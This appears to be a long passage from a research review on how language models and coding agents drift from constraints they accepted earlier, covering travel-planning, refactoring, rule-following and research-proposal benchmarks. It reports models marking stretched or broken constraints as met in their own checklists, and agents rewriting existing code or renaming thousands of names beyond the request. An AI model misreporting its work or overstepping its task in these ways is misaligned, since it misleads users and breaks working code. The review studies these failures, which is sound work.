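*Flex-TravelPlanner* (Oh, Kim and Oh, 2025), an earlier benchmark, tested whether the order of requests matters. It used 120 trips from TravelPlanner, a test that gives each request in a single message. Programs with a formal solver soon mastered TravelPlanner, as *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) notes. *Flex-TravelPlanner* gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each set of constraints either all at once or over two or three turns. The budget was a *global* constraint, because it depends on the whole itinerary. Room type, house rules and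 cuisine were *local* constraints, because each concerns one part of it. The prompt contained all the hotel and restaurant data, so the models didn't have to search.

The table shows how often the final plan stayed within budget in the one-turn and two-turn versions.

| When the budget was stated | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Together with everything else | 52% | 44% |
| In the first turn, before a local constraint | 47% | 45% |
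| In the second turn, after the local constraints | 63% | 67% |

In the first row of the table, an early budget did about as well as one stated together with everything else, so most of the gap between early and late budgets comes from the advantage of stating the budget last. One possible reason is that a model that already has a finished plan can look for cheaper options. With three turns, the advantage shrank to 8 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Llama. Oh and colleagues place the emphasis differently, concluding that models struggle to keep to a budget when local requests follow it.

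The same experiment provides more direct evidence of broken constraints. Oh and colleagues compared each plan before and after the local request. Consistently, more plans went from meeting the budget to exceeding it than went the other way. This comparison comes close to measuring commitment drift, because the model had met the constraint before breaking it.

The researchers also wrote 134 dialogues in which the second message expressed only a preference, such as eating at a certain kind of restaurant twice "if possible". They set the budget too low for any plan to satisfy the preference. The right response was to ignore the preference, but GPT-4o exceeded the budget in 59% of cases and Llama in 62%.

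Later systems did better on the multi-turn test, and the order of requests mattered less. *ATLAS* (2025) describes a team of agents that checks and revises its plans. *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) compares ATLAS with its own system and with ReAct, a simpler agent. The figures below are the percentages of three-turn dialogues that ended in a plan with no violations. In this version of the test, the global constraint was either the budget or the number of travellers.

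| System | Global constraint last | Local constraint last |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 15.3 | 17.2 |
| ATLAS (Gemini-2.5-Pro) | 33.6 | 31.8 |
| HiMAP-Travel (Qwen3-8B) | 37.5 | 37.3 |

These results don't refute the earlier finding. A plan counts only if it meets every constraint, so the results could hide a change in the budget score alone. It is also unclear which model ReAct used. Bui and colleagues list GPT-4, but *ATLAS* describes the agent as its own system with plan revision and interleaved search turned off.

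### Losing the budget within one plan

Bui and colleagues also use the term "constraint drift", but they apply it to an agent writing a single itinerary. The user states the budget once and sends no further messages. The agent plans one day after another while its search results pile up in the context window. On five-day trips, an agent that worked this way satisfied the budget constraint on 98% of first days, 76% of third days and 42% of fifth days. HiMAP-Travel's figures were 99%, 95% and 91%.

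The proposed explanation is that the model pays less attention to the budget as the text grows, but arithmetic could produce the same curve. If the daily figure compares the money spent so far with the budget for the whole trip, later days have to do worse because spending accumulates. An agent that chose an expensive hotel on Monday may run out of money by Friday even if it pays as much attention to the budget as it did at the start.

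HiMAP-Travel changes several things at once, so its success doesn't settle the question. A coordinator first suggests how much to spend on each day. Separate agents then plan the days in parallel, so none has to read the others' search results. A shared record tracks the spending and rejects any choice that would exceed the total. In single-message tests, the full system produced a plan with no violations for 52.8% of trips. This fell to 45.6% without the parallel agents, 43.2% without the shared record, and 39.8% without the coordinator. Bui and colleagues attribute the loss from removing the coordinator mainly to budget failures. Dividing up the money in advance therefore seems to matter at least as much as keeping the context short.

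### The same trip in one message

*TRIP-Bench* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes the single-message comparison that DRIFT-Bench lacks, but only for one model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Its dialogues have up to 15 user turns, and the user may withdraw requests, return to an earlier version or merge two plans. The simulated user points out the model's mistakes in one version of the conversation but not in another.

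The table gives the percentage of tasks passed under the benchmark's loose criterion, which allows one broken user constraint and two planning flaws.

| Type of task | One message | Conversation with corrections | Conversation without corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 79 | 71 | 68 |
| Medium | 53 | 41 | 32 |
| Hard: many small updates | 30 | 36 | 25 |
| Hard: impossible requests, later withdrawn | 14 | 14 | 0 |
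| Hard: vague requests | 32 | 26 | 25 |
| Hard: two plans to switch between or merge | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| All tasks | 46.3 | 40.0 | 31.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 failed more than half of the tasks even when one message contained all the requirements, so planning was the larger obstacle. Spreading the requirements over a conversation without corrections lowered its score by another 15 points. Scores fell less on tasks with many small updates than on tasks in which the user withdrew requests or switched plans, so the number of turns doesn't seem to be the main reason for the drop. When users withdraw requests or switch plans, the model has to work out which requirements still apply.

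Under the strict criterion, which allows no violations, conversation did even less harm. The model passed 10.0% of tasks from a single message, 10.8% in conversation with corrections and 5.0% in conversation without them. Shen and colleagues also report that single messages did about 10 points better on requirements that involve the whole trip, such as fitting visits into opening hours. Performance in conversation held up well on narrow requirements such as a cancellation policy. The benchmark does not score earlier constraints separately. GPT-5.2, the best model tested, passed 45% of tasks in conversation under the loose criterion and 18.5% under the strict one.

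The conversation causes a larger share of the failures when the task itself is easier. TurnFlow, the general conversation benchmark by a different group of Chen and colleagues, retested cases that models had consistently failed, with everything in a single prompt. Models then passed 81% of the constraint-tracking cases and 78% of those that require combining constraints from different turns, so most of these failures came from the conversation. Choosing between a few dishes is simple once all the rules are in one place, whereas planning a week's itinerary remains difficult.

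TurnFlow also has more recent results than Trip+, which appeared in June 2026. In November, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, both newer than the Kimi and DeepSeek models in Trip+, passed 93% and 91% of TurnFlow's constraint-tracking scenarios. They passed only 48% and 55% of the scenarios in which a firm rule should override a preference. GPT-4o and Llama had a similar problem with budgets. These scores are only weak evidence about travel specifically, because 4 of the 100 constraint-tracking scenarios concern travel and 81 concern food.

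### What a retention score leaves out

None of these travel tests requires the assistant to confirm a constraint before the researchers check whether it keeps it. A model can also accept a constraint by following it, but Trip+'s score ignores whether the previous plan did so. If a model picks the wrong hotel in the first turn and never corrects it, intent preservation counts the same mistake again in every later turn. A measure of drift would look only at constraints that the model had already met:

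$$\text{drift rate} = \frac{\text{constraints met in turn } t-1 \text{, still in force, and broken in turn } t}{\text{constraints met in turn } t-1 \text{ and still in force in turn } t}$$

Trip+ checks the constraints turn by turn, so the researchers could probably calculate this from their existing results for consecutive turns that both contain a plan.

Intent preservation also covers things nobody agreed to in the conversation, such as preferences inferred from the traveller's profile. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview's valid plans met only 64% of these preferences, and 99% of those plans had a pacing problem, such as too little rest. A tiring itinerary may suit the traveller badly without breaking anything the assistant agreed to.

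The tests may also make remembering easier than it is in practice. Trip+ instructs the agent to treat earlier constraints as active until the user cancels or changes them, and some user messages repeat the reminder, as the couple's did. Real travellers rarely give such reminders, and their messages are less clear than generated ones.

Even a proper drift rate would include both forgetting and poor planning. A model that drops the couple's hotel after they ask for the garden may have forgotten the hotel, or it may have found no other way to stay within budget. Researchers could tell these apart by asking the model, just before it plans, to list the constraints that still apply. If the model lists the hotel but leaves it out of the plan, it hasn't forgotten it.

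## How well do coding agents keep to new names and earlier rules?

Coding agents often leave renames unfinished, and in long sessions they seldom follow every rule the user set. There is much less evidence about the failure in Kawada's example, where an agent acknowledges a new name and later uses the old one. The closest studies count calls that don't match an earlier definition, or rules that changed partway through a session.

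Suppose a user asks an agent to rename `customer_id` to `client_id` throughout a project, and to report errors with the project's logger, never with `print`. Several things can go wrong:

- The agent changes 17 of the 20 places where the name occurs and overlooks the rest. This is an *incomplete rename*.
- The agent changes all 20 and reports that it has finished, but an hour later it writes a new function that uses `customer_id`. This is a *return to the old name*.
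- The agent agrees to use the logger and later writes `print`. This is a *broken rule*.

Commitment drift occurs when an agent returns to an old name or breaks a rule it had accepted. An incomplete rename is harder to classify, because the agent agreed to change every occurrence but may not have found them all. In that case, it failed to carry out the commitment rather than going back on it. A compiler or language server can find many leftover names, but only if the old name no longer refers to anything.

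### Incomplete renames

Programming editors have long been able to rename one variable and update every reference to it. *Coordinated renaming* is harder, because changing one name means changing related ones. If `CustomerAccount` becomes `ClientAccount`, the method `processCustomerProfile` should probably become `processClientProfile`, even if neither piece of code refers to the other. *Propagating Developer Intent through Agentic Coordinated Refactoring* (Bellur, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) studies this task in Java projects. People find it difficult too. One developer who had relied on memory told the researchers, "I left a few places where the old naming was still used."

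The main example comes from Apache Flink, a data-processing system in which a developer replaced the term "JoinHint" with "QueryHint". The developer renamed 24 classes, methods, fields and other elements, which affected 280 places in 39 files, but deliberately kept the old term in public methods such as `getAllJoinHints`, which other people's programs may call.

Bellur and colleagues prompted Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to continue from the first rename. It renamed 6 of the 24 elements and reached 4 of the 39 files. They then tested it on ten other coordinated renames from Flink, this time also giving it a tool for safe renaming. On average, it made 27% of the developers' renames (its *recall*), and only 21% of its renames matched theirs (its *precision*). It changed many names that the developers had kept, but not all of these unwanted changes are broken commitments. Renaming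 `getAllJoinHints`, for example, breaks a commitment only if someone has told the agent to leave public methods alone.

The researchers' own system, CoRenameAgent, keeps a record of what the developer wants the rename to cover. This *Declared Scope* has two parts, both in ordinary language. The pattern $p$ gives the change of name, and the guard $g$ gives the condition under which it applies. In the Flink example, the scope ended up as:

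$$\langle p, g \rangle = \langle\, \text{join} \mapsto \text{query},\ \text{not a public method} \,\rangle$$

The guard starts empty. The system infers the pattern from the developer's first rename, looks for matching names in the same file, and proposes a change for each. If the developer accepts, the editor's renaming tool makes the change. When the developer rejected the proposal for `getAllJoinHints`, the system added the exception for public methods to the guard. It then used the same scope to search related files.

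CoRenameAgent correctly renamed 19 of the 24 elements, and Claude Code correctly renamed 6. The comparison is uneven because CoRenameAgent also had the developer's answers to guide it. A test on 1,573 renames from seven Java projects shows the effect of each factor more clearly. A simulated developer accepted or rejected each proposal based on what the real developers had done. All four versions used the model o4-mini, and the figures are percentages.

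| Version | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 46 | 17 |
| With search across files | 11 | 64 |
| With search and the developer's answers | 20 | 63 |
| Full system, which also turns rejections into a guard | 47 | 56 |

Searching more files found most of the names, but it also produced a flood of wrong proposals. The developer's answers alone reduced these only a little. Precision more than doubled once the system generalised from the rejections, at the cost of some correct renames. (Precision must refer to proposals here, since the simulated developer would have stopped the wrong ones.)

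Some agents find most of the old names but also make many unnecessary changes. In the main test on the same renames, Codex with GPT-5.4-mini found 73% of them, compared with 53% for CoRenameAgent, but its precision was only 28%, compared with 45%. Another agent, OpenCode with o4-mini, once replaced `doc` with `document` across a whole project and made more than 3,700 unnecessary renames. A ledger entry for a name change is therefore incomplete until it also includes the exceptions.

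Renaming is one kind of *refactoring*, which means changing the structure of code without changing its behaviour. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 70 refactoring tasks, each in a single message. Tests and an AI judge graded the results, and the judge used a checklist that included whether the agent had removed obsolete code. Every model passed the tests on 60 to 80% of the tasks. With the checklist included, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code solved 49%, GPT-5.4 in Codex 44% and Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code 32%. In a meaningful share of tasks, even the best model missed some of the places that call the changed code. Scores generally fell as the required changes grew, but rose slightly among the largest tasks, many of which were mass renames that an agent can do with mechanical bulk edits.

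One of these tasks was to add a method called `RunSourceData` to k6, a load-testing tool, and delete the old method `SetMain` along with two fields that stored its data. Opus 4.7 did both. Sonnet 4.6 added the new method but left the old code next to it. This is an incomplete job rather than drift over a conversation, but it makes a later return to the old name more likely to go unnoticed, because a new call to `SetMain` would still compile.

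An earlier benchmark suggests that some agents leave refactors unfinished because they lose track of their own edits. In *RefactorBench*, Gautam, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran SWE-agent with GPT-4 on 100 tasks that each required changes to several Python files. It solved 22% of them (18% in the paper's running text), while a human developer with five minutes per task solved 87%. No run solved a task that required changes in more than six files.

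SWE-agent had access to only its five most recent steps. When Gautam and colleagues added a running summary of all its edits, the share of tasks it solved rose by a relative 43.9%, from about 20%. Kawada's list of constraints, by contrast, added at most 2.5 points. One likely reason is that the summary gave SWE-agent information it no longer had, whereas Kawada's list mostly repeated what was already in the conversation.

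### Going back to an old name

The closest count of how often models return to an old name comes from *An Empirical Study of Interaction Smells in Multi-Turn Human-LLM Collaborative Code Generation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which sorts problems in programming conversations into nine types of "interaction smells". One type, *signature mismatch*, covers calls to a function, class or method that do not fit its definition from an earlier turn. In one conversation, the model defined a function that takes an `EventBus` as its second input, then called it with a `CollisionEvent` in the next turn. Using an old name would be a similar mistake, because it also contradicts a definition the model has already given.

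Zhang and colleagues also had six models write code for a simulated user over as many as 11 turns. Signature mismatches were rare, ranging from 0.8% of replies for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 4.8% for Qwen2.5-72B. Most of the replies probably didn't follow a rename, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a model returns to an old name after one.

*RefactorBench* includes a demonstration closer to the example but gives no rate. While an agent was working, the researchers had another program rename a function the agent had already edited. The agent learned of the change from a summary of the current state and chose to look at the new code.

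A direct test would be easy to build. An agent would rename a variable, confirm the change, and then work on several unrelated tasks. The user would then ask for a new function that needs the variable, and the researchers would check which name the agent used. The old name would have to remain valid somewhere, as `getAllJoinHints` did in Flink. Otherwise the agent might use it, get an error message and correct itself before anyone counted the mistake. The researchers would also have to record whether the agent reopened the renamed code before writing the function. An agent that has just read `client_id` in a file has less need to remember the rename than a chatbot that relies on the conversation.

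### Rules that models confirm and then break

Zhang and colleagues' study of interaction smells includes a very clear case of a model breaking earlier rules in a real conversation. The user told the model to act as "DevBot", answer only "Received" unless given a direct instruction, explain any solution before writing code, never repeat import statements, and leave the name of the programming language off its code blocks. The model confirmed these rules point by point. The user then pasted code and told it again not to repeat the imports. The model rewrote the code without being asked, repeated the imports, labelled the block as Python and skipped the explanation.

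This meets all four conditions for commitment drift. It happened within one turn, just after the user restated the rule about imports, so the rule can't have dropped out of the model's context. But one conversation with an unnamed model can't show how common this is.

The tests with a simulated user did measure rates, but for a broader kind of failure, the *must-do omission*, in which a reply leaves out something the user required in an earlier message. These omissions occurred in 50% of DeepSeek-Chat's replies, 59% of GPT-4o's and 79% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Only 1 to 6% of replies did something the user had forbidden, though that rate also depends on how many prohibitions the tasks contained.

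The omission rates are high partly because of how the conversations ended. Each conversation stopped once a reply scored at least 9 out of 10, or after 11 turns. More than half of Gemini's replies therefore came from conversations that never succeeded, where a single unmet requirement could count as an omission repeatedly, as in Trip+.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a kind of ledger written in ordinary language. Before each reply, GPT-4o listed the constraints still in force, leaving out any the user had replaced, and passed the list to the model under test. The share of replies with omissions fell from 59% to 46% for GPT-4o and from 62% to 58% for Qwen2.5-32B. The effect on finished tasks was small. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 78.3% to 83.3%, probably a gain of three tasks, since all published success rates are multiples of one sixtieth.

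Forgetting seems to account for a small share of the failures in real coding conversations. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 378 conversations from public chat logs, which include older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An AI judge found that the models had failed to follow 52% of the instructions. The researchers break down roughly 660 of these failures by type of request, and attribute 46 of them, or about 7%, to forgetting an earlier instruction.

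The mean distance in those 46 cases was 2.65 turns, but this does not mean that models forget an instruction after about three turns. Zhang and colleagues counted from the first request of a given type, such as fixing a bug, to the first failure on a request of that type, even if the two requests concerned different bugs. Most of the conversations also had four turns or fewer, which left little room for greater distances.

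### Rules in long coding sessions

Agents that work on files over many turns face more rules than these chatbots did. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models build 100 software projects in Claude Code, over five to ten user messages each. Each turn came with an average of about 13 rules, about things such as naming, the language of comments and when to run tests. Some rules were in the user's messages, and others were in a policy file such as `CLAUDE.md`, which the agent reads at the start of a session.

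The first three columns of figures give the percentage of rules that each model followed. The last column gives the percentage of turns in which it followed every rule.

| Model | Turns 1–2 | Turns 9–10 | All turns | Turns without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 85.8 | 76.1 | 80.4 | 12.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4 | 76.2 | 78.6 | 8.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 81.3 | 72.2 | 76.5 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.6 | 67.7 | 74.7 | 6.4 |
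| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.7 | 62.5 | 73.2 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.6 | 58.2 | 71.0 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 76.4 | 59.6 | 70.0 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 73.3 | 65.0 | 68.8 | 2.0 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 75.6 | 57.6 | 66.9 | 2.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.4 | 49.7 | 64.7 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 50.5 | 60.6 | 1.1 |

The figures in the last column are very low mainly because there are many rules. If GLM-5.2 had an independent 80.4% chance of following each of 13 rules, it would follow all of them in about 6% of turns, but it did so twice as often.

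The decline over time is more interesting because the number of rules doesn't directly affect the percentage followed. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents lose context in long sessions. However, each checklist covers the "immediate" constraints of its turn. If that excludes rules from earlier user messages, much of the decline comes from failing to follow new instructions in a project that has grown larger and more complicated. The rules in the policy file test memory better because they apply from the start, and compliance with them declined much less than compliance with the user's messages. Wen and colleagues recommend putting important rules in that file.

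They also found that naming conventions were among the harder rules to follow, as these require consistency across many files. Models also had more trouble with a rule that replaced an earlier one than with a completely new rule. A rename is this kind of replacement, because the old name remains in the conversation and the model may use it instead of the new one.

*EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the program still does everything the user has asked for, whereas *MTAC-IFBench* mostly checks how the agent works. (A different Shen and colleagues made TRIP-Bench.) Thirteen agents worked on 26 tasks of 5 to 15 rounds, keeping the same files throughout. After each round, the researchers ran tests for the new requirements and for all earlier ones still in force. An agent that failed any test was eliminated and scored zero for the remaining rounds.

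Opus 4.7 earned 54% of the credit, GPT-5.5 52% and Opus 4.6 44%, even though the best of four attempts counted in each round. When the agents instead started each round from a correct solution to the previous ones and had a single attempt, Opus 4.7 passed 77% of rounds, GPT-5.5 74% and Opus 4.6 79%. Shen and colleagues conclude that much of the difference comes from the agents building on their own earlier work.

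The scoring rule alone would produce a large gap, though. An agent that forgot nothing and had a 75% chance of passing any round would earn about 31% of the credit on a nine-round task with one attempt, because a failure also forfeits all later rounds. With four independent attempts, it would earn about 65%. Real attempts by the same model tend to fail in similar places, so forgetting isn't needed to explain a score between these two figures, such as Opus 4.7's 54%.

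In 87 to 90% of failed rounds, the main problem was a missed requirement. The strongest agents also introduced *regressions*, in which a new edit breaks something that used to work. Agents in the middle group often left behaviour in the code that the user had since replaced. Shen and colleagues give shares of 18.2% for regressions and 28.6% for outdated behaviour, but neither can be a share of all failed rounds, because missed requirements were the main problem in at least 87% of them.

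A regression in this benchmark comes close to a strict measure of drift. The agent receives the next instruction only if its program meets every requirement in force, so if an earlier requirement fails in the next round, the agent had met it and then broke it. The test results should therefore be enough to calculate the drift rate that the travel benchmarks lack. That rate would cover what programs do, but not names or working rules.

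Outdated behaviour is the opposite fault, since the user has already released the agent from the requirement.

### Agents that follow outdated rules

Putting important rules in a policy file means someone has to keep it up to date. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested what happens when the file is out of date. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might require `print` while the code used a logger. They asked Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol to add a feature to each project.

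The agents followed the file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code mentioned the conflict between the two in 79 of 80 runs and in most cases followed the file anyway. Codex mentioned it in only 2 of 80 runs. Codex also rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the model receives the two sources. The agent software presents the file as instructions, but the model sees the code only as tool output. Developers train models to prioritize instructions over tool output so that malicious text in a web page or file can't take control of the agent. To test the explanation, Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's own instruction file telling the agent to follow the existing code wherever it conflicts with the documentation. The agents then followed the code in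 91.4% of choices, and Codex stopped rewriting it.

The original behaviour was an error only because the file was out of date, which the agents had little way to know. The same conflict would arise if a team had just adopted a new convention and not yet converted its old code. The agent should then follow the file, and the added sentence would make it break a current rule. Xu and Wu tested only projects in which the file was outdated. A date on each rule, or a note of which earlier rule it replaced, would help an agent decide which source to follow.

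Paths that no longer exist are a less ambiguous case. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three outdated instructions from real projects and had two models fix bugs with each instruction left as it was, corrected or deleted. One project, pyflow, had moved its tests from `tests/ifds` to `tests/analysis/ifds`, but its instruction file still gave the old location, and the agents ran the outdated command in 78 of 80 runs. The second project's file described an outdated procedure for adding a component, which the agents followed in about two thirds of runs. In the third project, they never used the outdated location because the tasks didn't require it.

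The pyflow result is the closest to a measured rate of using an old name, but it isn't commitment drift, because nobody had told the agents about the move and they followed the record. An outdated ledger entry could cause the same mistake in an agent that had acknowledged the new name, and the old name would pass a check against that ledger.

The mistake was also easy to miss. The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the instruction they had. But when the instruction gave the outdated test command, Claude Sonnet 5.5's first check of its repair ran no tests in 19 of 40 runs, and the way it shortened the output could make the command look successful. The model needed about two extra tool calls per run to recover. No agent corrected the instruction file, so the next session would start with the same wrong path.

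Correcting the path got rid of the wasted work. Deleting the instruction helped less, because agents sometimes still guessed the old folder name. In the run that Mehtiyev and colleagues trace step by step, Sonnet also had to work out how to run the tests.

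## Why do models break constraints they can still recite?

A model can break a constraint that is still in its context window and restate it correctly when asked. The best-supported causes are pressure from later requests and the influence of the earlier conversation, including the model's own answers. Some constraints are also hard to meet even when the model keeps track of them. Distance from the original instruction explains little over the first dozen turns, although compliance may decline in much longer conversations.

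### Accurate restatements, non-compliant proposals

The clearest evidence comes from Kruthof's DriftBench, which contains 38 research briefs from 24 scientific fields. Each brief sets an objective, five to eight hard constraints, such as a limit on resources or a minimum sample size, and three to five forbidden moves. Seven models wrote research proposals under four conditions, for a total of 2,116 runs:

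- **Single message:** the model gets the brief and writes one proposal.
- **Neutral conversation:** over six turns, the user only writes "Continue."
- **Pressure:** over six turns, the user asks for more novelty, a stronger design or one more component.
- **Checkpoints:** the user applies the same pressure, but the model has to go back over the brief after turns 2 and 4.

After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and asked the model, in the copy, to restate the objective, the constraints and the forbidden moves. The original conversation continued without this question, so it could not act as a reminder. The last restatements were 97.3% accurate on average, and all those that the output limit did not cut short were at least 80% accurate.

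A run counts as "knows but violates" if the last restatement is at least 80% accurate but the final proposal scores less than the full 4 points for keeping the hard constraints. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judged the same proposals. The table gives percentages for the pressure condition, and its last column is the average share of a brief's hard constraints that the proposal did not fully meet.

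| Model | Knows but violates (Opus judge) | Knows but violates (GPT-5.4 judge) | Constraints not fully met (Opus judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9 | 42.1 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8 | 68.4 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 80.3 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4 | 95.9 | 7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0 | 98.7 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3 | 96.1 | 7.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4 | 96.1 | 15.2 |

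Most of these cases are mild. The Opus judge gave 91% of them a 3, meaning the proposal stretched a constraint without plainly breaking it. One stretched constraint is enough for a run to count as a failure, so Llama can fail in 93% of runs while missing only 15% of individual constraints. Human raters noticed more plain violations than the Opus judge did. They found at least one in 37% of the pressure runs they checked, compared with 8% of the single-message runs.

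The rates in the table also include faults that were there from the start. The published mean scores imply that the Opus judge found fault with about 22% of the single-message proposals and 50% of those written under pressure. For the GPT-5.4 judge, the shares were roughly 72% and 83%. Only the increase under pressure can be drift, and it is much smaller than the headline rates.

The accurate restatements rule out the explanation that the model no longer had access to the constraint. They are weaker evidence about whether it took the constraint into account while writing. The brief was still in the context window, so the model could copy the constraint from it when asked. The question also directed the model to the relevant passage, which a request to make the proposal more novel doesn't do.

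The models' own checklists did not reveal the problem either. Kruthof asked the models to end their final proposal with a list of the constraints. For the five commercial models, the judge found 282 stretched or broken constraints in the pressure and checkpoint runs. At least 72% of them appeared in the model's checklist, nearly always marked as met and never marked as broken. A model openly renegotiated the constraint in only two cases, for example by saying that the requested addition would not fit the brief. The other cases lack the open retraction that would make them a change of plan rather than commitment drift.

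### Pressure from later requests

The neutral conversations let us separate the effect of the user's requests from that of extra turns. Both kinds of conversation had six turns, but adherence was about 0.33 points lower (on the 0-to-4 scale) under pressure. Longer proposals did not account for the difference.

Most of the decline also came early. Kruthof scored individual turns for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Under pressure, the share of Flash-Lite's proposals with a stretched or broken constraint rose from 42% in the first turn to 79% in the second, then only to 87% by the fifth. The neutral prompt produced no such jump. The brief was only slightly further back by the second turn, so the request to change the proposal explains the jump better than distance does. GPT-5.4 received the same requests and never exceeded 21%, so a model can accommodate this kind of pressure without giving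 up the constraints.

Pressure doesn't explain every failure in this benchmark. In a small pilot with coding briefs, Flash-Lite broke or stretched a constraint in 19 of 20 single-message runs, where nobody asked for changes, and in 16 of 20 runs under pressure.

*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off in household planning. The benchmark has 307 tasks, such as removing wrinkles from a suit. It reveals hidden constraints only after the model proposes a plan that breaks them. The house may have no iron, for example, or the user may dislike high-heat tools. The model revises its plan until the plan breaks no constraints, the model repeats itself without progress, or it runs out of turns.

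Some plans met every constraint but were still poor, for instance because they wouldn't have achieved the goal. Liu and colleagues told four models what was wrong with these plans and let them revise up to six times. Success rose by around 10%, but the share of plans that met all the constraints fell by roughly 40% for the two open-weight models and 20% for the two proprietary ones. The researchers suggest that the models were fixing the most recently reported problem while neglecting older requirements.

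This result comes close to measuring commitment drift, because each revision started from a plan that met the constraints. However, the model had never been told about some of them. Tasks had about 41 constraints on average, and the benchmark reveals a constraint only after a plan breaks it. A revised plan could therefore break a constraint that the model didn't know about and had never accepted.

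### Distance and prohibitions

If distance were the main cause, compliance should fall steadily as a conversation gets longer. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tested this with conversations that contained one lasting constraint, such as a price limit or a required format. Later messages stayed on topic without repeating the constraint. A reply passed if it followed the constraint and answered the current request.

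Seven models took 125 tests each, and on average 90.9% of replies passed at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 64% to 54%, while the other six models moved by at most four points in either direction. Zhu and Yuan then tested those six in longer conversations, using constraints that involved numbers, formats and logical rules. The models followed the rule in 94% of replies at turn 12, 96% at turn 30 and 90% at turn 50. The drop between turns 12 and 50 amounts to three replies out of 72. A separate pilot with three models showed a larger decline, with GPT-5.4 going from 96% at turn 12 to 82.5% at turn 50. Distance from the original instruction may matter in long conversations, but the evidence is limited.

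*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026), presented at ICML 2026, reports a much steeper decline, but only for prohibitions. Gamage had 12 models debug a fictional web application. In the second turn, each model read a policy file with eight rules. Three required something in every reply, such as the incident number INC-08453. The other five prohibited bullet points, headers, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". Between turn 5 and turn 25, the user asked for a long report that tested all eight rules.

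In some trials, the researcher also added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, totaling about 10,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of Mistral Large 3's reports that followed a rule.

| Rule and condition | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points, no added tools | 73 | 53 | 37 | 33 | 27 | 20 |
| No bullet points, 20 added tools | 50 | 53 | 37 | 43 | 33 | 20 |
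| Include the incident number, no added tools | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The paper's headline result, a fall in compliance from 73% to 33% between turns 5 and 16, applies only to this prohibition in this model. Without the added tools, Mistral's compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell, from 100% to 53% by turn 25, but it followed the other three prohibitions in at least 87% of reports. Its compliance with the positive instructions stayed at 93% or higher.

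Gamage recorded results for individual rules in only three other models. Qwen 3.5 also used more and more bullet points, but it often broke a positive instruction too, by leaving out the required marker at the end of its reports. Nemotron 120B was erratic on both kinds of rule, and Gemma 4 31B broke no rules without the added tools. In DriftBench, models broke or stretched prohibitions less often than any other type of constraint, at 2.5%, compared with 19.8% for limits on resources. It is therefore too broad to conclude that prohibitions decay. Bullet points may simply be a strong habit, especially when the user wants a long technical report.

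Gamage argues that the model attends less to the policy file as text accumulates, but keeps following positive instructions because every reply that contains the incident number gives it an example to copy. A reply without bullet points doesn't show that they are banned. "No flights on Sunday" would be vulnerable for the same reason, since an itinerary that avoids Sunday doesn't mention the ban.

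All eight rules came from the same file in the same turn, so distance alone cannot explain why some failed and others held. Adding tools tested the claim about attention more directly, with mixed results. The tools made Qwen and Nemotron use more bullet points at every depth. For Mistral, they made a clear difference only at turn 5, although the 10,000 extra tokens should have diluted its attention at later turns too.

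A third set of trials tested whether length caused the added failures by replacing the cloud tools with neutral tool descriptions of at least the same length. The neutral text accounted for 38% of the added failures in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none in Llama 3.3 70B, so the content of the descriptions mattered more than their length. But Gamage didn't run these trials on Mistral, Qwen or Nemotron, the three models that had trouble with bullet points, so the experiment doesn't establish why their compliance fell. It also used only formatting rules, so it doesn't show whether a ban on revealing passwords would weaken in the same way.

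### The model's own earlier text

Once Mistral uses bullet points in a reply, that reply becomes part of the conversation and may encourage more of them. Gamage acknowledges that this could inflate the decline and suggests testing this by replacing the model's earlier replies with flawless ones.

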